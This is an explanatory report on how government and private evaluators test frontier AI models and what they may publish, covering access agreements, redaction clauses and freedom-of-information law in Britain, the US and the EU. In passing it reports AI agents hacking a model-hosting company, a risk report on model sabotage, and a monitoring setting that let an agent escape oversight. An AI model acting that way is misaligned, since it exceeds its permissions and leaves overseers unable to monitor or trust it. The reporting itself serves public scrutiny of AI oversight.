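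The Semafor column also argued that the science is immature. It compared today's models to the aircraft of the 1920s and suggested that the government isn't hiding a good way to check them, because nobody has one yet. This is a fair warning against treating a government review as proof of safety, but a weak reason for secrecy. If the tests are crude, outside researchers could help find their faults. Londoño complains that without seeing the criteria, nobody can tell whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions are sound.

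Another concern is speed. Trump dropped the first version of the order over fears of delay, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. This is mainly an argument for short reviews. It could also support secrecy if developers, who take part voluntarily, handed over their models more readily when they knew the results would stay private. But publishing the definition of a covered model wouldn't make reviews any longer.

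Critics also worry about favouritism. Londoño points out that people may suspect cronyism when the government clears a model, and political hostility when it restricts one. There is no public evidence that a review under the framework has favoured anyone, but people have some reason to be suspicious. In April, days after CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, started the job, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought this was because of the White House's feud with Anthropic, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. Even a government that treated every company fairly would find that hard to prove while its criteria were secret.

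Supporters and critics also want different things from a review. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group that asked the White House to release the framework, says the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Londoño wants the government to give a second opinion on developers' safety claims. The Semafor column replies that few people expect anyone to certify a model as "safe". That is probably true, but a second opinion is less than a certificate. An evaluator could endorse a developer's claim about one safeguard without vouching for the whole model.

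### Secret results and secret criteria

Much of this disagreement is easier to settle if we separate the criteria from the results. Suppose the government's rule is that Larch, the imaginary crossword model, needs further review if beginners can get the solution out of it in more than one in ten attempts. Publishing this rule wouldn't help a cheat, and it would let the public ask whether the government had applied the same rule to Larch's competitors. The result, 46 successes in 60 attempts, is more sensitive while the safeguard is still broken, because a cheat could use it to choose which model to try.

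Criteria can be sensitive too. A developer that knew the exact threshold might adjust its model to score just below it, and a detailed description of the most worrying attacks might expose weaknesses in the government's own defences. But an evaluator can explain a test without revealing its questions, as CAISI does with its private software benchmark. The White House could publish its definition of a covered model, the kinds of harm it tests for and who makes the decision, while keeping the tasks and the precise threshold classified.

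The case for keeping results secret is stronger, but it depends on the result. A finding that a model can attack a particular system may need to stay secret until someone has fixed the system. The government seems to have less reason to keep its review of a model secret when the model is already on sale and the developer's chief executive has announced the review himself.

### From the September accord to December

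In the White House Accord of 29 September, companies agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their AI systems behave as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking into others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company's own auditor might produce useful findings, but the accord does not oblige the government to publish anything.

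Trump then put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that one of Clayton's main priorities is a system, possibly compulsory, for companies to report incidents. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Such a system would tell the government more about what goes wrong, but whether the public would also learn more depends on rules that the force has yet to propose. It has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, or until about the beginning of February 2027, to do so.

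Clayton's appointment may make publication less likely. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees the appointment as part of a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. Two former officials told AP anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

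AP also wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports had stopped. The quoted claim is too sweeping, because the centre released a draft guide to measuring uplift on 24 November, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. Such a guide can help others improve their tests, but it contains no results for any model.

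A private partner has published some findings. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and Scale tested about 30 models. The models answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. They usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private. This is a workable way to get results to the public, but the findings are the company's. Scale's head of policy said the government would have to do the analysis and make the policy decisions.

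The centre does not seem to have resumed its reports on models. As of early December 2026, its most recent appears to be the July assessment of Kimi K3. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the only government test results made public for either model came from Britain.

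## What do access agreements with developers allow an evaluator to say?

The British and American evaluators test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. An access agreement covers what the developer will share and what the evaluator must keep confidential. Neither government seems to have published the terms that govern its reports on models. Most of the public evidence comes from private evaluators, which negotiate with the same companies and have been more open about the terms they agreed to.

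### What developers hand over

Developers often share a model before they have finished it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. These copies reveal what the company is about to sell. They may have faults that the company will fix before launch, so a finding about a checkpoint could misrepresent the finished product.

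A version of a model with its safeguards removed is more dangerous if it leaks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use one to get help with a cyber-attack. An evaluator that can examine a developer's filters also learns how to get past them. Technical data can give away trade secrets too. Some evaluators see the probability that a model gives to each possible next word, and an expert can sometimes use these probabilities to work out the model's size and design.

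The developer may also supply information about its training data, its safeguards and the results of its own tests. This helps evaluators interpret their own results and check the company's claims, but if it got out, competitors could copy the design choices and attackers could exploit the weak points. An evaluator that works with several companies (CAISI has agreements with at least five) might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

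Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary crossword model, lends the evaluator an early copy and a note on how its safeguard works. The safeguard compares each request with the exact wording of the current week's clues, so anyone who read the note could get round it by rewording the clues. The evaluator therefore has to keep the note's contents secret. Nobody could work out the safeguard's design from the test score, 46 successes in 60 attempts, but the evaluator could only get that score because the developer lent it Larch. How much an access agreement affects publication depends largely on whether a result like that counts as the developer's confidential information.

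### What is public about the agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American access agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as memoranda of understanding that had no legal force and gave the institute access to models before and after release.

When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST announced that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. The announcement mentions information-sharing, joint research and "voluntary product improvements", but not what CAISI may publish. NIST does not appear to have released the text of the 2024 or 2026 agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether the renegotiation changed CAISI's right to report on American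 models.

AISI's agreements are also voluntary, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes. AISI has memoranda with several developers, including Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 Argon it was testing in October 2026. There seems to be no public clause setting out what AISI may publish about these companies' models.

Even if a memorandum has no legal force, an evaluator may not be free to speak, because it may also have signed a binding non-disclosure agreement. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors list these agreements among the usual legal safeguards. It isn't publicly known whether the British and American evaluators have signed any.

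### The clauses that control publication

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) discusses many of the possible terms. The paper is about letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. The examples below come from private evaluators, and a government might get better or worse terms.

The definition of confidential information matters most. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. This protects trade secrets, but if "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learns through its access, Larch's score is confidential and the developer can block the whole report. A list of narrow categories is safer, though some categories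 are broader than they look. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that developers should be able to remove "commercially sensitive" information. A bad test result is commercially sensitive, which is presumably why he added that developers should not remove findings merely for being unfavourable.

A right to correct errors can help readers as well as the developer. In summer 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI let them come back twice to fix limitations in earlier versions of their report. On the last visit, they received a more complete set of transcripts.

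However, a developer can also present a disagreement about judgement as an error, or press for milder wording. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting in outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A developer may therefore be able to soften a report without using any formal power.

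Redaction is the removal of particular passages, such as the explanation of Larch's safeguard. A developer could misuse it by leaving the conclusion in place and removing the evidence, so that nobody can check the conclusion. The terms for the investigators at OpenAI let the company redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that began a project inside OpenAI in November, got a narrower clause. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is an improvement, but it is hard to enforce, because a company that wants to hide an embarrassing passage can usually find another reason to remove it.

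A delay gives the developer time to fix a fault before attackers read about it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "responsible disclosure periods" in its protocols for outside assessors. A delay with no fixed end can work like a veto. By the time the report on Larch comes out, the developer may have replaced Larch, and the newspaper may have paid several prizes to cheats. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting the time a developer has to point out errors and ask for redactions.

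Some developers want a veto over evaluators' reports. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it hasn't worked with before, while they learn how its models operate. A new evaluator might well misunderstand a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But a developer with a veto can also block reports because they are unfavourable. If it commissions ten evaluations and blocks the four least favourable, the public will see six favourable reports, which will give a false impression even if they are all accurate.

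A veto is harder to hide if the evaluator has the right to disclose that a test took place. If people know that an evaluator tested Larch in March and no report has appeared by June, they can ask why. But the developer may advertise the test as an endorsement. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice with OpenAI. An evaluator in this position needs the right to correct the developer's account of its findings.

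An evaluator also needs to be free to describe the test conditions. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on access that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers should treat a reassuring result from five days of testing differently from one that took five weeks.

A survival clause sets how long the duty of confidence lasts after the agreement ends. The public accounts of these agreements don't give a period. Without such a clause, an evaluator could publish a company's design secrets as soon as the agreement ended. But a permanent duty could stop an evaluator from discussing a fault in a model that the developer withdrew years ago. A fairer clause would end the duty when the information becomes public or stops being sensitive. For a government evaluator, the law on information requests may limit how far it can keep a promise of confidence.

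### From silence to a full report

Charnock and colleagues compare four approaches to publication. In the most secretive approach, the evaluator reports privately to the developer and the public never learns that a review took place. This protects secrets and gives the developer the least reason to refuse a review, but it puts no public pressure on the developer to fix anything.

Under the second approach, the evaluator announces the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates, but not its findings. The authors warn that this may falsely reassure people who take a company's participation as evidence that its practices are adequate.

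A summary report gives the main findings and recommendations, the access the evaluator had and the limits of the work, but leaves out the detailed evidence. A detailed report adds the methods, the specific findings, the evidence for them and any open questions. It can also explain how the agreement restricted the evaluator. On the scale from the crossword example, a detailed report goes as far as methods and kinds of task, and need not include the prompts and transcripts.

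The paper also considers an exit clause, which could apply to either kind of report. The developer could block the findings, but the evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of its work. The paper acknowledges that this might persuade more companies to take part but would also let a developer keep adverse findings from the public.

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct errors and redact a narrow range of information, but the evaluator would have editorial control and would state whether any redactions affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans for carrying out the evaluator's recommendations and its reasons for rejecting any important ones.

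The proposal about redactions would work like this for Larch. If the developer removed the description of the safeguard, the evaluator could write, "We have left out how the safeguard works. This does not affect our conclusion that beginners can get round it." If the developer instead removed the number of attempts, the evaluator could write, "Readers cannot judge our success rate without a figure that the developer asked us to remove." Neither statement reveals what was removed, but the second gives readers a reason to be more cautious.

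The case for quarterly reports rests mostly on comparisons with industries such as banking and nuclear power, and on two short projects at AI companies. The authors concede that detailed reports take more work, risk exposing more information and may put off companies that take part voluntarily. A sentence about redactions would burden a developer much less, so a government evaluator could reasonably ask for it first.

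### How METR handles withheld evidence

METR already does some of this when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the complete version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. When it reviewed part of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) drew on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions and on five passages that the public could not see. In both reviews, METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence.

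In attestation, an outsider who has seen withheld material confirms that it supports a published claim. This allows some checking without releasing the material, but readers have to trust the outsider. In one review, Anthropic was asked to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, but METR was unable to publish the answers (METR, 2025).

METR used a different procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first sent each company a private report. The companies had to approve any non-public facts that METR disclosed, but METR didn't need their approval for the public report itself, including its opinion of them. The weakness of this procedure was that METR removed some supporting context without marking each gap.

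Embarrassing details could still be published. A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and the report disclosed that changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity and let it avoid the monitoring entirely.

### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman similarly promised employee-level access, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

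The companies' terms were less generous at first. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers had meanwhile signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings.

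A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, so it would let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator with different rights to publish, with only METR in the top tier.

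OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the terms that have become public.

| Evaluator and developer | Can the developer block the report? | What can the developer remove? | Can the evaluator explain what is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | It could redact nearly all of it | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work | Yes, the report discusses the redactions |
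| METR at Anthropic | No | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Yes, and it can say whether it agrees |
| Anthropic's middle tier | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| SecureBio and others in Anthropic's lowest tier | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not reported | Confidential information, including evidence, but not for being unfavourable | Yes |
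| AISI and CAISI with any developer | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes it as essential to the project. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

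Critics were more concerned about access than about editing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent company has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but agreed that it had not kept that promise.

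The critics are right that a developer can keep records out of a report without censoring it, by never showing them to the evaluator. So the right to publish is much more useful when the evaluator can also ask for further evidence and tell readers if the developer refuses. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give the evaluator a specific reason for each refusal.

All these terms come from agreements with private evaluators, but governments could ask for them too. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports, so it would struggle to argue that no developer could accept that. It might still want tighter terms for a foreign government than for an American non-profit.

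### How AISI lost and regained access

A right to publish is of little use to an evaluator that has no access to the model. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic withheld from AISI, came out on 1 September 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Mint reported that Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models.

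On 24 September Politico reported the White House's request, made by the Office of the National Cyber Director, to put American testing first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models two days earlier. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official who told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that statement only if American agencies had already finished testing the model or the policy had exceptions.

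It is less clear whether the White House's request explains the loss of Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause. But Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before the request became public, and ITPro could not confirm a reason at the time.

None of these accounts links the episode to AISI's publications, and the restriction ended about two weeks after AISI published its critical findings on GPT-6 Astra.

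The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, citing the Telegraph. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. According to LBC, the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He confirmed the same day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. It isn't clear whether these included Mythos 5.1.

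AISI could not have prevented this episode with a better contract, because the White House was not a party to its agreements with the developers. Narayan was confident that access would continue, but The Indian Express also quotes him warning that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

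## What does the law require a government to release or withhold?

A government evaluator can promise to keep a developer's secrets, but the law determines which records the government must release when a member of the public asks for them. Britain, the United States and the European Union all grant a right to see official documents, subject to exemptions (legal grounds for refusing a request). Most exemptions permit refusal but don't require it, so an evaluator can often publish more than a requester could demand. A few other rules forbid an evaluator from releasing information, whether or not anyone has requested it.

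### The British exemptions

AISI is part of DSIT, so DSIT has to answer requests for AISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone can make a request, and DSIT normally has 20 working days to reply. If it refuses, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can read the withheld document and order its release. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

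Four exemptions matter most for AI evaluations.

| Section of the Act | Test | Does the department have to weigh the public interest? |
|---|---|---|
| 24, national security | Exemption is "required for the purpose of safeguarding national security" | Yes |
| 35, policy | The information relates to "the formulation or development of government policy" | Yes |
| 41, confidence | Someone else supplied the information, and release would be "a breach of confidence actionable by that or any other person" | Not as a separate step, but a strong public interest can defeat the claim of breach |
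| 43, commercial interests | The information is a trade secret, or release "would, or would be likely to, prejudice the commercial interests of any person" | Yes |

When the department has to weigh the public interest, it can refuse a request only if the case for secrecy "outweighs the public interest in disclosing the information". If the two are equal, it has to release the information.

The national security test is easier to meet than the word "required" suggests. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) on a request to DSIT interprets "required" as "reasonably necessary". There must be a real possibility of harm, but the harm need not be direct or immediate. The request was for a contractor's report on disinformation during the 2024 general election. DSIT at first withheld the whole report, claiming that no redaction could make it safe to release. Nine months after the request, during the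 ICO's investigation, DSIT released a redacted version, and the ICO upheld the redactions.

A separate exemption, Section 23, covers information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, and the government can withhold it without weighing the public interest in release. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of one of those agencies, GCHQ, so if it helps AISI with a test, the government can withhold its contribution much more easily than AISI's own work.

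The policy exemption is weaker for test scores than for advice to ministers. Once the government has made a decision, statistics that informed it no longer count as part of policy formulation. The confidence exemption covers only information the department obtained from someone else. A developer's note about its safeguards qualifies, but a score that AISI measured itself generally doesn't, unless releasing it would reveal something the developer supplied.

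In 2006, a tribunal applied this limit to a contract between the airline Ryanair and Derry City Council, which owned an airport. The council wanted to keep the contract secret, but the tribunal decided that it had not "obtained" the terms from Ryanair, since the two had negotiated them together. By the same reasoning, AISI would struggle to use section 41 to withhold its access agreements, although it could still argue that releasing them would harm someone's commercial interests.

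### The Home Office decision

The closest British case to a request for an AISI report is probably one the ICO decided on 8 June 2026, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Someone had asked the Home Office about its evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications. The ICO ruled that the department was entitled to withhold the information under the exemptions for policy formulation and confidence.

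The decision shows that a British department can keep an AI evaluation secret without claiming a threat to national security, even though asylum seekers have an obvious interest in how well the tools work. But it doesn't mean AISI could withhold any report it liked. The Home Office was piloting tools for its own use, so its evaluation could inform a policy it was still developing. An AISI test of a chatbot already on sale may have no such link to a policy. The ICO also decides each complaint on its facts and isn't bound by its earlier decisions.

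### The American exemptions

The American Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has nine exemptions, most of which don't require an agency to weigh the public interest. Since 2016, however, an agency has been able to use an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. It must also release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

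Exemption 1 covers material that is "in fact properly classified" under a presidential order on national defence or foreign policy. An official can't use it merely by calling a document sensitive. Judges may check whether the classification was proper, but they usually defer to the government's judgement about the danger of releasing the material.

Exemption 5 protects internal communications that the government could keep from an opponent in court. It covers legal advice as well as the drafts and recommendations that come before a decision. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that an agency can't use the protection for deliberations to withhold a final opinion it applies as policy. An evaluator can therefore withhold draft comments on whether a model is dangerous more easily than the final rule it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous.

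Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential". For more than 40 years, when a company had to give the government information, courts generally treated that information as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each shop took in food stamps. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the likely harm to the shops was too small.

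The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It held that information is confidential at least when it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for the minority, would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

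A developer's account of how it trained a model would easily pass this test if the company kept it private and CAISI promised to do the same. The evaluator's own findings may not pass, because it didn't obtain them from the developer, but they can still qualify if they would reveal what the developer said. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold records about Boeing's changes to the 737 MAX, which had been grounded after two crashes. The records included some of the agency's own comments, which would have revealed Boeing's technical information.

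The Trade Secrets Act usually bars an agency from releasing information that Exemption 4 allows it to withhold, because courts have read the Act as covering at least everything the exemption covers. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets or similar confidential information "to any extent not authorized by law" must be removed from the job and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A company that learns of a planned release can also ask a court to stop it. An evaluator's staff will therefore be cautious about including a developer's information in a report unless the developer has agreed in writing that they may publish it.

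### The lawsuit over the testing framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is testing these rules in court by suing for the White House's confidential testing framework. On 4 August 2026, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the companies taking part would get its details. Three days later, Protect Democracy asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department for the framework's text and related records. It sued all four on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

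Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to make the agencies deal with the requests quickly. Agencies are supposed to answer within 20 working days but often take far longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* notes that the backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, when even a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average.

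The science office released 132 pages of records within two weeks of the lawsuit, but redacted almost everything in them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could read little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussion. He is a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, but anyone can check his description against the pages, which Protect Democracy put online.

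On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the text of the framework; the documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get early access to models; the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse; and records of the legal authority for both schemes.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. That agreement seems to have settled what the government would look for, not whether it would release what it found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its "Vaughn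 index", which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it.

The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Its strongest ground is probably national security, because it claims that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage", and a judge would be reluctant to second-guess that. Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations, looks weaker because the framework is finished and officials went over it with industry at meetings on 4 August.

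The government also relies on Exemption 5's protection for presidential communications, which can cover a final document. In 2013, however, a judge in the same Washington court ordered the release of a presidential directive on overseas development, partly because the government had distributed it widely. That directive was unclassified, so the case wouldn't help Protect Democracy if the framework is properly classified.

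Exemption 3 applies when another Act of Congress requires or allows secrecy. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with it, such as a warning about a software flaw. The Act seems less likely to cover seven pages of rules that the government wrote itself, unless those pages repeat what companies told it.

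The second item is a draft of the executive order, also seven pages long and dated 24 May, nine days before the president signed the order. The government has a strong case for withholding it, because Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and legal advice. But Protect Democracy had reasonably asked where the legal authority for the two schemes came from, and this draft is the only record the government listed on that question.

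The other 28 records are emails to AI companies, and one letter, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. Private customer lists fit Exemption 4 well after *Argus Leader*, although it would be hard to call a partner's name confidential if the partner had announced its own involvement. The records begin on 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials seem to have been clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules.

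Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November, and there doesn't appear to have been one since. Even if Protect Democracy won every claim, it would not learn what the government found when testing GPT-6 Astra, because none of the four categories covers test results.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power to test models, which AISI and CAISI lack. Since August 2026, Article 92 has allowed the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model (one that can do many different kinds of task) to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or to check whether the developer is following the Act when the documents the Commission has requested aren't enough. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or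 €15 million, whichever is higher, so it can't freely cut off access when it dislikes a published finding.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to "respect the confidentiality of information and data" obtained in their work. It specifically protects trade secrets, source code, investigations and public security. Authorities may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary" and must delete it once they no longer need it. But the article preserves their right to issue warnings. If the Commission found that a popular model would help almost anyone break into a bank account, it could warn the public without publishing the developer's code.

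The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its evaluation of a general-purpose model, but the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. These are the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, so some information that an American company might call secret has to be public in Europe.

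Under a separate 2001 law on access to the EU institutions' documents, EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, can request an unpublished evaluation. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security, whatever the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". This puts more of the burden on the requester than British law does.

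How much must be released will depend heavily on how EU courts treat AI evaluations. In merger and state-aid cases, they let the Commission presume that releasing any document in the file would do harm, so it need not examine each one. But in 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the release of most of a clinical study report on a muscular dystrophy drug, because the manufacturer had not shown specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. An evaluation of a model that millions of people use has more in common with a drug trial than with a merger file, but an investigation that might end in a fine looks more like a merger case. The Commission would probably argue for the presumption.

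### One request in three systems

Suppose an evaluator has written a report on Larch, the imaginary crossword model, which is now on sale. The report gives the score, 46 successes in 60 attempts. It also includes a page on how Larch was trained, copied from the developer's confidential notes, and describes the pretext that still gets Larch to reveal the solution. For this example, assume that cheating at the crossword threatens national security. A journalist who lives in France asks for the whole report.

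| Part of the report | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Probably released | Probably released, unless officials have classified them | Probably withheld during an investigation, less certain afterwards |
| Training details | Withheld as confidential | Withheld, and officials could be prosecuted for releasing them | Withheld, apart from what the developer has to publish |
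| Description of the weakness | Withheld while it still works | Withheld if classified, otherwise uncertain | Withheld while it still works |

The developer will object that a bad score would hurt its sales. In Britain that could bring the score within section 43, but the evaluator would then have to weigh the harm against the interests of people deciding whether to buy Larch. The argument is weaker in the United States, because the evaluator produced the score and did not get it from the developer. The journalist therefore has a fairly strong case there, provided that nobody has classified the result. CAISI's own reports contain similar scores for American models, so it would be awkward to claim that this one was too dangerous to release.

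Details of the weakness are hardest to withhold in the United States. Agencies used to withhold some unclassified information that people might misuse by relying on an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2011, in a case about Navy maps showing the possible effects of explosions at a weapons store. Since then, no general exemption has covered information that is dangerous but unclassified. CAISI would have to get the details classified or find another law that allowed it to withhold them. The 2015 cybersecurity law might apply if the developer had reported the weakness itself, but this is less likely if CAISI's own testers discovered it.

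All three systems allow partial release, so one secret page would not normally justify withholding the whole report. The British or American evaluator would probably send the journalist the score and black out the other two parts. The journalist would have a much better chance of getting the description of the weakness if she asked again after the developer had repaired Larch.

### What an agreement can promise a developer

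An access agreement can't override any of these laws. A British department that promised never to release a developer's information would still have to release it if the ICO ordered it to and any appeal failed. American courts have refused to let agencies exempt documents from FOIA simply by promising confidentiality. Since *Argus Leader*, such a promise helps to make information confidential, but the information must still be commercial, come from outside the government and actually be private. FOIA's exemptions also don't authorize an agency to withhold anything from Congress.

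The promise of confidentiality in the June executive order has the same limitation. It can serve as the assurance mentioned in *Argus Leader*, but it can't create an exemption under Exemption 3, because only Congress can do that.

An agreement can still be very useful to a developer. It can record which information the company considers secret, and why, when the company hands it over. Such a record is much more convincing than an objection made after a journalist has asked for the information. The evaluator can promise to tell the developer about any request and consider its views before replying, which American agencies generally have to do for commercial information anyway. It can also promise not to volunteer the information. The evaluator could truthfully tell Larch's developer, "We will keep your training notes confidential unless the law requires us to release them, and we will tell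 you before we do."

The evaluator should not extend this promise to its own findings. Labeling Larch's score "confidential" may not prevent its release on request, but it would still give the developer grounds to complain when the evaluator wants to publish it.

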